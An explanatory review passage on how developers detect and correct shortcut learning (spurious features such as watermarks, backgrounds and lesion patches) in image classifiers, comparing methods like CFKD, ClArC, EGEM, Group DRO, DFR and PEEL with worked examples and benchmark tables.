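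Sun and colleagues recommend SHAP for checking ordinary networks, and they see Attri-Net's result as support for Rudin's argument that developers should prefer models people can read directly. Their evidence supports these recommendations for compact, visible artifacts. If an artifact covers 20% of a picture, at most half of its pixels can be among the top 10%, so even a perfect map scores no more than 0.5. A blurred background would be hard to measure this way. The researchers also knew which pixels to check, and no person had to find the artifact. They plan to study human users next and expect that to be the real test of the methods' usefulness.

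### When the explanation looks right

False reassurance from an explanation may be worse than a false alarm that wastes some of a developer's time, because the developer stops searching. Linhardt, Müller and Montavon (2023), in *Preemptively Pruning Clever-Hans Strategies in Deep Neural Networks*, describe a user who downloads a model that someone else trained on horse pictures with copyright tags. The user's own pictures have no tags. The model classifies them correctly, and its heatmaps highlight the horses, so the user accepts it. Once in use, the model classifies a picture of a cat with a copyright tag as a horse.

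The small horse-and-tag network shows how a heatmap can be faithful and still mislead. For a picture of a horse without a tag, LRP assigns a relevance of 1.0 to the horse and 0 to the tag, which exactly explains that prediction. But adding a tag to an empty picture would raise the score by 1.5, more than adding a horse would. The input gradient would reveal this only because "tag" is a separate input in the small network, whereas no single pixel in a photograph represents a tag.

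Clustering doesn't help here either, since the user has no pictures that contain the feature. Linhardt and colleagues tested this situation with an imagined user, whose data were chosen so that neither LRP nor SpRAy revealed a fault. Their remedy, Explanation-Guided Exposure Minimization, weakens the parts of the model that were not involved in the explanations the user accepted.

Even a correct explanation of a trained model applies only to that model. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that explanation research mostly describes what a trained network computes and seldom asks why training produced it. They point out that sparse autoencoders, separate networks that rewrite a model's activations as a small number of active features, can learn different features when training starts from different random values. They would rather predict a property from the training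 set-up and intervene before it develops. For shortcuts, this would mean knowing what to look for before anyone sees a heatmap. They acknowledge that researchers can routinely predict a model's final loss this way, but not yet its biases or robustness.

### Confirming a suspicion and discovering a fault

Adebayo and colleagues give practical advice for confirming that a model relies on a suspected feature. To check for a visible feature with heatmaps, a developer needs pictures that contain it and must explain the output for the class it is associated with. With TCAV, the feature has to be one of the concepts tested, and with influence functions, the test picture has to include it. All three checks require someone to have thought of the feature already.

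False alarms are also a bigger problem when developers are searching for an unknown shortcut than when they are checking a suspected one. A hypothetical method might flag 90% of the features a model relies on and 10% of those it ignores. If a developer suspects a particular tag and thinks there is a 50% chance that the model uses it, a flag raises that probability to 90%. Now suppose the developer has no suspicion and examines 100 features, of which the model uses only one, a shortcut. The method has a 90% chance of flagging the shortcut, but it will also flag about 10 features the model ignores, so only about 8% of the flags will be right.

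Ten false leads are manageable if the developer can test each one by editing pictures, as Lapuschkin and colleagues did with the horse tags. But these tests won't help the developer find a shortcut that the heatmaps never suggested, such as the blur.

Researchers have used explanations to find shortcuts that nobody seems to have been looking for, such as the horse tags, the blue padding and the coloured patches beside moles. In all three cases the feature was visible, the researchers had pictures that contained it, and they either examined many heatmaps together or compared heatmaps from different methods. But these discoveries don't show how many shortcuts the same methods missed. The coloured digits give a small indication, because the researchers had planted the colour themselves. SpRAy exposed five of the six networks that relied heavily on it.

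## How is a diagnosis turned into a corrected model?

A diagnosis may give a developer the name of a spurious feature, a list of the pictures that contain it, a direction in the model's activations, or an altered picture that changes the model's answer. To correct the model, the developer can then change the training data, the training objective, or the activations or weights of the trained network.

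### Changing the data

The simplest correction is to delete the affected pictures and retrain the model. As Anders and colleagues point out, this also throws away the valid evidence in those pictures. In PASCAL VOC, it would remove about a fifth of the horse pictures. Training a large network from scratch can also be very expensive.

Editing the pictures keeps the rest of their content. Taking out an opaque watermark is difficult, because the pixels underneath are lost, but adding one is easy. Anders and colleagues therefore cut the watermark out of an affected picture and blend it into pictures of every class:

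new pixel = (1 − α) × old pixel + α × watermark pixel

where α is 0 everywhere outside the watermark. Once the watermark is equally common in all classes, it no longer helps to predict the label. This requires a feature that someone can cut out and paste. A watermark qualifies, but the men's upper bodies in the swimming trunks pictures do not.

In explanatory interactive learning, a person corrects the data while the model trains. The person sees explanations of individual predictions and flags any that highlight something irrelevant. The affected pictures are then copied into the training data with noise or another pattern in place of the irrelevant part. The method's weakness is that people can flag only what an explanation shows them.

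### Counterfactuals as new training examples

*Towards Fixing Clever-Hans Predictors with Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation* (Bender, Anders and colleagues, 2023) describes this problem in a model that had to tell "primordial" follicles, an early stage, from "growing" ones in microscope images of rat ovaries. The two should be told apart by the number of layers of granulosa cells, which surround the egg cell. LRP heatmaps gave no sign that an accurate model used this criterion, and they didn't reveal what it used instead. The researchers then generated counterfactuals for a classifier trained on the follicles. To turn a primordial follicle into a growing one, the method made it bigger without adding any cells.

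Size has no location in a picture, so a heatmap can't point to it, but it is still a strong cue. *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (Bender, Delzer and colleagues, 2025) describes a collection of 1,507 follicles in which 776 of the 931 primordial ones are small and 459 of the 576 growing ones are large. Classifying every small follicle as primordial and every large one as growing would be correct for (776 + 459) / 1,507 = 82% of them.

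Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation (CFKD) uses such pictures to correct the model as well as to diagnose it:

1. Take a training picture with label y, choose another class, and alter the picture until the model assigns it to that class.
2. Show the original and the altered picture to an expert, who decides whether the altered one really belongs to the new class.
3. If it doesn't, add the altered picture to the training data with its original label, y.
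4. After going through the whole dataset, retrain the model, and repeat the process if necessary.

The enlarged follicle changes the model's answer but not the expert's, so it is added to the training data as an example of a large primordial follicle. The expert doesn't need to know that the model is using a shortcut.

Suppose a dataset has 98 pictures of waterbirds on water and 2 of waterbirds on land, and the model relies on the background. The counterfactuals for the 98 pictures replace the water with land and leave the bird unchanged. The expert still sees waterbirds in them, so the group of waterbirds on land grows from 2 to 100. If the dataset had no pictures of waterbirds on land, the group would grow from 0 to 98.

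CFKD now discards the altered picture if the expert agrees that the class has changed, whereas the 2023 version added it with the new label. Delzer and Bender explain that these pictures mostly fall into groups that are already large, so adding them would make the imbalance worse. For example, a counterfactual that changed both the bird and the background would add another landbird on land.

An altered picture that only just changes the model's answer does little to move the boundary between classes. In the 2023 version, the search therefore continued until the model gave the new class a probability of 0.8. A much higher threshold risks producing a picture that bears little resemblance to the original.

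CFKD can fail because of the expert or the counterfactuals. In the 2025 study, Bender and colleagues tested the expert's role on pictures of a small square, where the square's brightness determined the class and the background's brightness was spurious. A person's decisions improved the model, but random decisions reduced its accuracy to chance, so the improvement did not come from the extra pictures alone.

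The same study compared ways of generating counterfactuals. With a method called SCE, which changes one feature at a time and then looks for others, CFKD raised average group accuracy on a version of the squares task from 51.1% to 94.5%. With an older method, ACE, accuracy stayed at 51.1%. On photographs of faces with a spurious copyright tag, the two methods gave almost the same accuracy, 79.6% with SCE and 79.4% with ACE. Bender and colleagues say that some older methods favour features that cover few pixels, which may be why ACE worked for the tag but not for the background in the squares task.

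Someone also has to decide when to stop retraining. Since ordinary validation accuracy can hide a shortcut, CFKD uses feedback accuracy instead:

feedback accuracy = counterfactuals the expert accepts / all counterfactuals generated from the validation pictures

As the model starts to use the core feature, more of its counterfactuals change that feature, and the score rises towards 1. The score can't detect a shortcut that the counterfactual method never alters.

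CFKD also takes a lot of work. The 2023 study provides a page with two buttons for judging one pair at a time, and a faster version that groups similar changes so the expert can reject a whole cluster at once. The work is harder with many classes, because each counterfactual covers a change to only one other class. With 1,000 classes, each picture has 999 possible targets.

### Changing the objective

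Developers can also leave the pictures alone and penalise the model for using the wrong evidence. The training procedure then minimises

classification loss + λ × explanation loss

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. In Right for the Right Reasons, a method by Ross and colleagues (2017), someone marks the regions of the training pictures that should not matter, and the explanation loss grows with the input gradients in those regions. Rieger and colleagues (2020) use the same kind of objective but calculate the explanation by contextual decomposition, which separates the contribution of a chosen group of features from that of everything else.

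Marking regions of an image works for a tag in a corner, but not for the size of a follicle, because the follicle covers the same pixels as the cells the model should rely on.

A low penalty also doesn't prove that the model has stopped using the feature. Anders and colleagues raise this objection because a model's heatmaps can be changed almost at will without changing its predictions. The problem can also arise without tampering. For example, the network from an earlier section has the score min(1, horse + tag). For a picture with both features, the gradient for the tag is 0, so a gradient penalty on that picture would also be 0. But adding a tag to an empty picture raises the score from 0 to 1.

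Right Reason ClArC (RR-ClArC) replaces the marked regions with a concept activation vector, v, which represents the spurious feature. ClArC stands for class artifact compensation, a family of methods that Anders and colleagues started. As Delzer and Bender describe it, the explanation loss is

(∇[m · f(a)] · v)²

where a is the picture's activations in the chosen layer, f(a) is the list of class scores, and the gradient is taken with respect to a. The list m gives each class a weight. A weight of 0 leaves that class uncorrected, which is useful if a feature is spurious for one class and valid for another. Water is a poor reason to answer "duck" but a good reason to answer "lake".

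In the small horse-and-tag network, the score is h1 + 0.5 × h2, where h1 = 0.5 × horse + 1.5 × tag and h2 = horse. The tag's direction in the hidden units is (1.5, 0) and the gradient is (1, 0.5), so with m = 1 this penalty is 1.5² = 2.25. Reducing the weight on h1 to 0 removes the penalty, but the horse then adds only 0.5 to the score instead of 1.0, because h1 also responded to the horse. As training continues, the classification loss can raise the weight on h2 from 0.5 to 1, which restores the horse's full effect.

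To use this method, one must choose a layer and a value for λ, and label which pictures contain the feature, at least for a representative sample. If v points in the wrong direction, the penalty discourages the model from using a different feature instead.

### Changing the activations

Projective ClArC (P-ClArC) uses the same kind of vector but can correct a model without retraining it. It inserts a new layer that replaces each activation vector a by

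(I − vvᵀ)a + vvᵀz

where v has length 1, I is the identity matrix, and z is the mean activation of clean examples, which lack the spurious feature. The first term removes the part of a that lies along v. The second puts the average clean amount in its place.

Let v = (0, 1), a = (3, 5) and z = (1, 0.5). The first number in each activation vector measures the core feature and the second measures the spurious one.

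- (I − vvᵀ)a keeps only the first number of a, which gives (3, 0).
- vvᵀz keeps only the second number of z, which gives (0, 0.5).
- The corrected activation is (3, 0.5).

Every picture now has 0.5 as its second number, so the rest of the network can't use that number to tell pictures apart. P-ClArC uses the clean mean instead of 0 so that clean pictures change as little as possible. For example, a clean picture with activations (3, 0.5) doesn't change.

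The calculation works this well because v has no core-feature component. Suppose instead that the fitted vector is (0.6, 0.8). The amount of a along v is then 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 5 = 5.8, while for z it is 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 1.0. P-ClArC therefore subtracts 4.8 × (0.6, 0.8) = (2.88, 3.84) from a, which leaves (0.12, 1.16). The core feature has almost disappeared, and the spurious one is still more than twice its clean value. P-ClArC also distorts clean pictures, changing (3, 0.5) to (2.28, −0.46).

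Anders and colleagues found that some pictures in ImageNet's "stole" class have rounded corners, a harmless-looking artifact of how someone prepared them. All of these pictures also show the same person in the same blue stole, so a vector fitted to them can represent the corners, the stole, or both. When the researchers applied P-ClArC at an early layer, the corners lost relevance. At a later layer, the blue stole lost relevance instead, although it is what the network is supposed to recognise. Separating the two features would take pictures that have only one of them.

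The choice of layer also matters for other artifacts. The laptop lids, which look almost identical in every affected picture, were easiest to remove at an early layer. Mannequin heads vary in position and pose, and P-ClArC removed them more precisely at a later layer. Finding the right layer may take many trials.

P-ClArC also applies the same correction to every picture and every class, so it would remove water as a cue for lakes as well as for ducks. A later variant, Reactive ClArC, is designed to limit this harm by suppressing the feature only under certain conditions.

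Whether the network needs retraining depends on the data. If the artifact appears in only one class, the original decision boundary often works well now that all the pictures look clean. Otherwise, developers may have to fine-tune the layers after the correction. The earlier layers stay fixed because changing them could encode the feature in a new direction that v no longer covers.

### Adding the feature instead of removing it

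Augmentative ClArC (A-ClArC) adds the spurious feature to a picture's activations, instead of pasting a watermark onto the picture itself. It uses the same formula as P-ClArC, except that z is now the mean activation of the examples that contain the spurious feature. If that mean is (2, 5) and v is again (0, 1), the activations of a clean picture change from (3, 0.5) to (3, 5).

Without retraining, this change would make the model worse, because if the model treats the tag as evidence of a horse, that evidence is now also present in pictures of cats. A-ClArC therefore fine-tunes the later layers on the changed activations with the correct labels, so that the network learns that the tag does not indicate a class. In their ImageNet experiments, Anders and colleagues changed a random half of the activations and trained for ten passes through the data.

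A-ClArC retrains the later layers so that they can learn to use better evidence, while P-ClArC only blocks the old evidence. The extra training becomes tedious if developers find and correct one artifact after another. Both methods depend on how well the vector represents the artifact. For the class "ocarina" (a small wind instrument), A-ClArC failed to remove the relevance of a coloured pattern, possibly because the pattern varied too much between pictures for one direction to represent it.

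### Pruning what nobody has approved

All the ClArC methods require examples that contain the spurious feature. Linhardt and colleagues designed Explanation-Guided Exposure Minimization (EGEM) for users who have only images without that feature, so it weakens any part of the model that did not contribute to the explanations those users accepted.

For the weight w that connects unit i to unit j in the next layer, EGEM balances two aims. The new weight should give nearly the same explanations as the old one on the user's pictures, and it should be small. In the simplest case, the method minimises the average over the user's pictures of

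(a × w × d − a × w_old × d)² + λ × (w × d)²

where a is the activation of unit i, and d measures how strongly the output depends on unit j. The first term is the change in the explanation. The second, which doesn't contain a, measures how strongly the model would respond if unit i became active. If a and d are independent, the best weight is

w = w_old × mean(a²) / (mean(a²) + λ)

Suppose a unit that detects horses has a mean squared activation of 4 on the user's pictures, a unit that detects tags has 0.01, and λ is 1. The weights from the horse unit keep 4/5, or 80%, of their size. Those from the tag unit keep 0.01/1.01, or about 1%, even though the user never had to see a tag.

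This fails if one unit responds to both features, as h1 does in the small network. A second version, PCA-EGEM, therefore prunes combinations of units. It applies principal component analysis to the activations for the user's pictures and shrinks the directions with little or no variation. In the small network, clean pictures have hidden values of (0.5, 1) with a horse and (0, 0) without one, so they vary only along the line through those two points. With a very small λ, PCA-EGEM removes variation off that line and leaves variation along it almost unchanged. A horse still adds about 1.0 to the score, but the tag's effect drops from 1.5 to about 0.6. The tag still has some effect because its direction is not at a right angle to the horse's.

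EGEM can't distinguish a shortcut from a valid feature that is missing from the user's pictures. If none of the pictures shows a horse lying down, EGEM may prune what the model needs to recognise one. Linhardt and colleagues found that accuracy on clean pictures tended to fall when they used few examples, and that too much pruning removed useful features. In one of their ImageNet tasks, where the shortcut was a grey frame around pictures of mountain bikes, no method they tried improved accuracy on pictures with the frame.

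Choosing λ is difficult because the user doesn't know what the shortcut is. They can measure how much the pruning lowers accuracy on clean pictures, but not how much it helps on pictures that contain the shortcut. Linhardt and colleagues suggest using the strongest pruning that lowers validation accuracy by no more than 1% to 5%. Unlike retraining on the same few pictures, EGEM can't teach the model a new shortcut, because it only reduces the model's sensitivity.

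### Corrections that use group labels

Two widely used methods involve no explanation but require group labels.

Group distributionally robust optimisation (Group DRO) replaces the average loss over all examples with the loss of the worst group. It looks for the model that minimises

the largest value, over all groups g, of (average loss on g + C/√n)

where n is the number of examples in the group. In practice, each training step uses all the groups but gives more weight to those with higher losses so far. The term C/√n gives small groups extra priority, because models usually do worse on new examples from them. With C = 1, it adds 0.05 to the loss of a group of 392 pictures and 0.35 to that of a group of 8.

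As with reweighting, a large network can defeat this objective by memorising the small groups. Group DRO therefore needs either a strong penalty on large weights or early stopping.

Deep Feature Reweighting (DFR) changes only the network's last layer. It assumes that the network has already learned to detect the core feature but gives it too little weight, which fits what Izmailov and colleagues found inside networks that rely on shortcuts. Developers briefly retrain the last layer on a dataset with equal numbers of pictures from every group, preferably pictures the network has not trained on.

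The smallest group limits the size of this dataset. Delzer and Bender trained on 800 pictures, and in one version of their data, two of the four groups had only 8 pictures each, so a balanced set would have just 32. The last layer of their network, ResNet-18, has 512 inputs, so it can easily fit all 32 pictures without learning which inputs matter. More spurious features make the shortage worse because they split the pictures into more groups. With two classes, one spurious feature gives four groups, and three give sixteen.

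The methods differ in which labels and examples they require:

| Method | Labels for the spurious feature | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Group DRO | For all training and validation pictures | Some from every group |
| DFR | For enough pictures to make a balanced set | Some from every group |
| ClArC methods | For a representative sample | At least one class with and without the feature |
| CFKD | None | No exceptions to the shortcut needed |
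| EGEM | None | Pictures whose predictions and explanations the user accepts |

Datasets seldom come with the labels that Group DRO and DFR need. Developers can take them from SpRAy's clusters of explanations, as Anders and colleagues did for their concept vectors.

Errors in the clusters carry over into the correction. Suppose the cluster for waterbirds on land contains all 8 real examples and 8 waterbirds on water that SpRAy misplaced. DFR would match these 16 pictures with 16 correctly labelled waterbirds on water. If the same thing happens with the landbirds, the background agrees with the bird in 75% of the supposedly balanced data, so using the background can still improve the last layer's predictions on that data.

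## How well do the corrections work?

Most evidence for a correction comes from the researchers who invented it, who also choose the datasets, settings and rival methods. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* reports that researchers seldom compare similar methods, partly because the methods differ in what information about the shortcut they assume is available. Delzer and Bender ran one of the few comparisons that include corrections based on explanations. They deliberately made the test hard, with few pictures and very strong spurious correlations.

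| Dataset | Core feature | Spurious feature |
|---|---|---|
| Squares | Brightness of a small square | Brightness of the background |
| Smiling | Whether a person is smiling | How opaque a watermark is |
| Blond | Hair colour | Gender |
| Camelyon17 | Cancer cells in a tissue sample | Colour cast, which differs between two hospitals |
| Follicles | Layers of cells around the egg cell | Size of the follicle |

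All the datasets except Follicles came in two versions. In the symmetric version, the spurious feature matched the class in 98% of the pictures of each class. In the asymmetric version, this was true of only one class, and the feature was split evenly in the other. Including Follicles, there were nine versions in total. The eight artificial ones had 800 training pictures and 200 validation pictures each, so a minority group had 8 pictures for training and 2 for validation. Follicles kept its natural proportions, with 93 training pictures in its smallest group.

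For each version, Delzer and Bender trained a ResNet-18 from scratch and kept the network with the best validation accuracy. On symmetric Squares, this network's validation accuracy was 97.5%, but its average group accuracy on the test set was 51.1% and its worst-group accuracy was 1.8%. They applied five corrections to the same flawed networks. CFKD, which adds counterfactual pictures to the training data, needs no group labels. They gave the other four methods the true group labels. The table gives the average group accuracy on the test set, and its last row is the plain mean of the nine results.

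| Version | Uncorrected | CFKD | RR-ClArC | P-ClArC | Group DRO | DFR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 51.1% | **94.5%** | 79.6% | 78.6% | 61.3% | 52.1% |
| Squares, asymmetric | 68.1% | 91.5% | **92.4%** | 85.2% | 77.1% | 73.9% |
| Smiling, symmetric | 51.3% | **79.6%** | 68.7% | 65.9% | 56.3% | 57.5% |
| Smiling, asymmetric | 59.4% | **86.6%** | 80.5% | 65.6% | 64.0% | 58.2% |
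| Blond, symmetric | 72.7% | **79.1%** | 74.5% | 74.4% | 73.0% | 73.1% |
| Blond, asymmetric | 76.2% | **87.2%** | 78.6% | 77.1% | 77.2% | 76.9% |
| Camelyon17, symmetric | 55.3% | 78.7% | **81.3%** | 72.1% | 72.6% | 63.2% |
| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 75.4% | 75.4% | 75.1% | 81.5% | 81.0% | **81.8%** |
| Follicles | 72.5% | **83.9%** | 79.8% | 76.6% | 79.2% | 82.7% |
| Mean | 64.7% | 84.1% | 78.9% | 75.2% | 71.3% | 68.8% |

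CFKD came first in six of the nine versions, and the three methods based on explanations had the highest means. Almost every correction helped at least a little, but even CFKD left large weaknesses. Its worst-group accuracy was 88.3% on symmetric Squares but about 52% or lower in four other versions, which is close to or below chance for two classes.

On asymmetric Camelyon17, CFKD left the average group accuracy unchanged and lowered the worst-group accuracy from 42.1% to 36.2%. Delzer and Bender could not explain the drop. The counterfactuals looked plausible to them, but judging altered pictures of tissue takes a pathologist's training. A hospital that used CFKD on such pictures could face the same problem.

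### Reasons to doubt the ranking

Bender was lead author of the paper that introduced CFKD, and Delzer co-wrote a later paper on it. The CFKD results for symmetric Squares and symmetric Smiling match those in the later paper to the decimal, so they are probably the same results rather than an independent replication.

CFKD also had an unusually good expert, because Delzer and Bender used a network trained on data with equal groups instead of a person. A developer who could train such a network would not need to correct the flawed one. The other methods had a different advantage, the true group labels, so the comparison does not show how CFKD would rank with a human expert who makes mistakes.

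DFR, which retrains only the last layer, was at a disadvantage because it had to reuse training pictures. Its inventors recommend unseen ones, but Delzer and Bender gave every method the same data. In the eight artificial versions, DFR had only 32 pictures, and the network usually classified all of them correctly already, which left almost no error to learn from. On Follicles, it had 372 pictures, of which the network initially classified 81.6% correctly. DFR finished within 1.2 percentage points of CFKD there, a difference that means little on a test set of about 150 pictures.

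The choice of settings was also unreliable. With two validation pictures in a minority group, the accuracy on that group can only be 0%, 50% or 100%, and a single picture changes the average group accuracy by 12.5 points. If a badly corrected model gets 30% of the exceptions to the shortcut right, its chance of getting all four validation exceptions right in a symmetric version is 0.3⁴, or about 0.8%. If a developer tries 200 such models and their errors are independent, there is an 80% chance that at least one gets all four right.

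This affected P-ClArC and RR-ClArC most, because they have the most settings to search. On Follicles, the P-ClArC model chosen using the validation pictures had an average group accuracy of 76.6% on the test set, although changing one setting would have given 81.1%. Group DRO and DFR have few settings, so their results depended less on luck. Delzer and Bender also trained only one starting network per version and used only one architecture. As they say, their results show practical trends, not a definitive ranking.

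### When nobody has the group labels

Delzer and Bender repeated the experiments with group labels from SpRAy's clusters of heatmaps. They got usable labels for only five of the nine versions: both versions of Squares, symmetric Smiling, asymmetric Camelyon17 and Follicles. Even some of these labels were poor. On symmetric Smiling, SpRAy assigned 30 pictures to the group of unsmiling people with an opaque watermark, but only 6 belonged there.

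For Blond, SpRAy often grouped the pictures by background colour instead of gender. For Camelyon17, it picked out a few pictures with a black bar across them. Both features may have been real shortcuts that the researchers had not planned, but they had no labels to check this. Automatic clustering almost never worked, so the researchers drew most of the clusters by hand, already knowing which feature they were looking for. A developer without that knowledge would probably do worse.

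Poor labels can make a correction harmful. With SpRAy's labels, RR-ClArC reduced the average group accuracy on Follicles from 72.5% to 68.8%. On symmetric Squares, SpRAy's labels were almost perfect, yet RR-ClArC scored 86.8% with them and 79.6% with the true labels. A seven-point difference between nearly identical sets of labels suggests that much of the variation in these results comes from chance.

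### Why removing one shortcut can strengthen another

Each of these datasets had one intended spurious feature, but ordinary photographs often have several. In *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2022) compared corrections on data with more than one such feature. The title refers to a fairground game in which another mole pops up whenever the player hits one.

Li and colleagues' UrbanCars dataset tests whether a model can tell city cars, such as sedans, from country cars, such as trucks. The background and an object beside the car each match the type of car in 95% of the training pictures, independently of each other, so both are misleading in only 0.25% of the pictures. Li and colleagues measured how far accuracy falls when only the background is misleading, only the object is, or both are. They found that many corrections reduced a model's reliance on one cue but increased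 its reliance on another.

They also studied ImageNet, where many training pictures of cartons have a watermark in Chinese characters, an artifact that Anders and colleagues had found by clustering heatmaps. Adding a similar watermark to every validation picture reduced the accuracy of a standard network, ResNet-50, from 76.1% to 49.4%. Another ResNet-50 had been trained on pictures with altered textures to correct for relying on texture. The watermark raised its accuracy on cartons by 52 points, compared with 40 for the standard network, so it seemed to rely on the watermark more in that class. But its overall accuracy fell by only 17.3 points, compared with 26.7, which suggests that it relied on the watermark less.

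Alavi found a clearer case on UrbanCars with Just Train Twice, a method that trains a model, then trains another with extra weight on the examples the first got wrong. The method eliminated the drop in accuracy from misleading backgrounds but increased the drop from misleading objects to 16.4 points. Its worst-group accuracy was still 71.2%, compared with 20.0% for ordinary training.

In *Peel, Don't Whack*, Alavi explains this pattern with a linear model in which every feature has a strength. The model is right if the features that point to the right answer have more combined strength than the misleading ones. An edit "covers" a shortcut if it varies the spurious feature at random and keeps the label, which teaches the model to ignore that feature. Suppose the car has a strength of 1, the background 4 and the object 2.

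| Misleading features | No edits | Background covered | Both covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 + 4 + 2 = 7 | 1 + 2 = 3 | 1 |
| Background | 1 − 4 + 2 = −1 | 1 + 2 = 3 | 1 |
| Object | 1 + 4 − 2 = 3 | 1 − 2 = −1 | 1 |
| Both | 1 − 4 − 2 = −5 | 1 − 2 = −1 | 1 |

Covering the background corrects the model's predictions on pictures where only the background was misleading. It also causes errors on pictures where only the object is misleading. The model still gives the object the same weight relative to the car, but it has lost the background cue that happened to outweigh the object.

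Alavi proves that in this model, covering more shortcuts never lowers the worst-group accuracy, although it can lower the accuracy of other groups. Some shortcuts can be left uncovered if the core feature is stronger than all of them combined. For example, if the car had a strength of 2.5, covering the background alone would make every total positive.

Deep networks mostly followed these predictions. Alavi trained networks to tell cats from dogs in pictures with four planted shortcuts, then tried every combination of covered shortcuts. When covering a shortcut removed a helpful cue and another misleading cue remained, accuracy fell by an average of 32.7 points. The effect was smaller in bird photographs with a spurious background and watermark:

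| Shortcuts covered | Only the watermark misleading | Only the background misleading | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.3% | 91.9% | 66.5% |
| Background | 93.5% | not given | 93.4% |
| Watermark | not given | 86.2% | 85.8% |
| Both | not given | not given | 98.2% |

A partial correction can therefore help, but a developer has to check every group to know which ones it harms. The guarantee also depends on Alavi's assumptions, including that the shortcuts are independent within each class. *MiMu* (2025) proposes a correction for several shortcuts at once. It says that how shortcuts interact is still unknown and suggests that one word or image patch may carry several of them.

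Having several shortcuts also makes it harder to know when to stop correcting. In an experiment with eight shortcuts, changing one cue rarely changed the network's answer because the other seven outweighed it. A test that counted changed answers found no shortcuts in three of five runs, while one that measured changes in the network's score found all eight.

### What happens when an edit is wrong

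If an automatic check accepts an edit that changed the bird as well as the background, the picture enters the training data with the wrong label.

Suppose every training picture is an edited one, the bird in the original always determines the label, and the edits cover the background but not a watermark that matches the label 90% of the time. If more than 10% of the accepted edits have changed the bird to the other class, the bird matches the label less often than the watermark does. Alavi's linear model then follows the watermark whenever the two disagree. In general, if the core feature matches the label with probability p, the share of wrong edits must stay below

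(p − r) / (2p − 1)

where r measures how well the uncovered shortcuts together predict the label. Here p is 1 and r is 0.9, which gives the limit of 10%. With no shortcuts left uncovered, r is 0.5 and the limit is 50%.

Real networks tolerated fewer wrong edits. In the bird photographs, with only the background covered, worst-group accuracy fell from 93.4% to 63.4% when 5% of the edits were wrong. Alavi attributes this to the unequal sizes of the two classes, and a formula that accounts for class size gives a limit of 3% wrong edits. But Alavi derived that formula after seeing the first prediction fail, so it needs a test on new data.

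PEEL, Alavi's correction procedure, therefore checks a sample of the accepted edits. It measures how much each type of edit changes the model's score, discards types that damage the core feature too often, and retrains the model on the rest. The table compares worst-group accuracy for two kinds of edits, exact and generated. PEEL selected the exact edits from a list of the benchmark's own operations, and an image generator made the others. DFR used group labels.

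| Method | Waterbirds | UrbanCars | CelebA, blonde hair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 74.1% | 20.0% | 44.8% |
| DFR | 92.2% | 86.9% | 89.9% |
| PEEL, exact edits | 93.5% | 94.1% | not available |
| PEEL, generated edits | 80.0% | 72.0% | 42.8% |

Exact edits are possible in Waterbirds and UrbanCars because researchers assembled those pictures from separate parts. Most developers would need generated edits, which did much worse than DFR. The generated edits rarely damaged the bird or car, but only 14% to 43% of the accepted ones changed the background to the other type. On CelebA, the check rejected the direct edit of gender in one run, and no edits remained in the other two.

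Alavi, the sole author, discloses that AI tools helped formulate the theorems, draft the proofs, and design and run the experiments. An AI model also checked the proofs. The simulations agree closely with the theory, but independent researchers should check both before anyone relies on the limits for wrong edits.

### When the same units carry both features

Deleting a shortcut from a network would be easy if some units responded only to the spurious feature. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2025), in *An XAI-based Analysis of Shortcut Learning in Neural Networks*, tested whether such units exist, using the skin lesion pictures with coloured patches. In their training data, 47% of the harmless lesions had a patch beside them and none of the cancerous ones did. When they inserted patches into test pictures of cancerous lesions, an ordinarily trained ResNet-18 recognised only 37% of the lesions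 as cancerous.

They gave each unit in the last layer before the classifier a spurious score, which is the share of its Grad-CAM heatmap that falls on the patch, averaged over 50 training pictures. Scores ranged from 0 to 0.8. Low-scoring units consistently responded to the lesion and high-scoring units to the patch, while those in between responded to one or the other, depending on the picture.

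| Correction of the ResNet-18 | Worst-group accuracy | Mean spurious score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37% | 0.40 |
| Switching off units that score above 0.7 | 40% | not given |
| DFR | 71% | 0.39 |
| PruSC, which learns which connections to remove throughout the network | 73% | 0.18 |

Switching off the obvious units barely helped, because many others also carried information about the patches. DFR nearly doubled worst-group accuracy, but average accuracy fell from 85% to 79%. The mean score stayed almost the same, and Le and colleagues conclude that DFR changes how the network combines its units without removing what it has learned about the patches. Later training on data with the same correlation might therefore restore the shortcut.

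PruSC reduced the network's focus on the patches. But when Le and colleagues used a similar technique to remove the connections that seemed to represent patches, accuracy on cancerous lesions without a patch fell from 57% to 49%. Those connections had apparently also helped the network recognise cancer.

The features were even harder to separate in vision transformers, networks that divide a picture into squares and process each square using information from all the others. Their units had low spurious scores, averaging 0.23, and the heatmaps were spread over much of the picture. Some parts of the network linked squares showing the lesion to squares showing the coloured patch. The low scores did not mean less reliance on the shortcut, since one transformer, ViT-B/16, had a worst-group accuracy of only 16%. DFR raised this to 76%, again without lowering the mean score.

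The spurious score depends on Grad-CAM, so a diffuse heatmap could be due to the explanation method as well as the network. Le and colleagues also had no equivalent way to isolate and remove whole components of a transformer, so their evidence that removal is difficult is stronger for convolutional networks, where they tried it and saw the damage.

### When is a correction worth attempting?

Delzer and Bender report that benchmark studies often have mixed results, with ordinary training sometimes matching or outperforming the specialised methods. They cite five such studies from 2021 to 2024, including one by Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz. As far as they know, none of these benchmarks includes CFKD or RR-ClArC. Developers should therefore include an ordinarily trained model in any comparison, preferably a pre-trained one with well-chosen settings.

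A correction makes most sense when editing pictures has confirmed the shortcut and the correlation behind it is likely to break in use. Otherwise it may do more harm than good. In Alavi's pictures of cats and dogs, the uncorrected network was right 99.2% of the time on ordinary test data, while the animal alone was enough for only about 73% accuracy. Removing the four planted cues would make the model much worse if they were certain to stay as reliable as they were in training. If they might disappear or reverse, the 99.2% is a poor guide to how accurate the model will be in use.

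Developers also need enough exceptions to the shortcut to measure how well a correction worked. If a model's true accuracy on a group is 80%, an estimate from 100 pictures has a standard error of 4 points, and one from 2 pictures has a standard error of 28 points. It may therefore be better to collect and label exceptions for a test set before trying another correction. The test should also cover other suspected shortcuts. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* warns that checking only the known shortcut can miss a model's switch to another.

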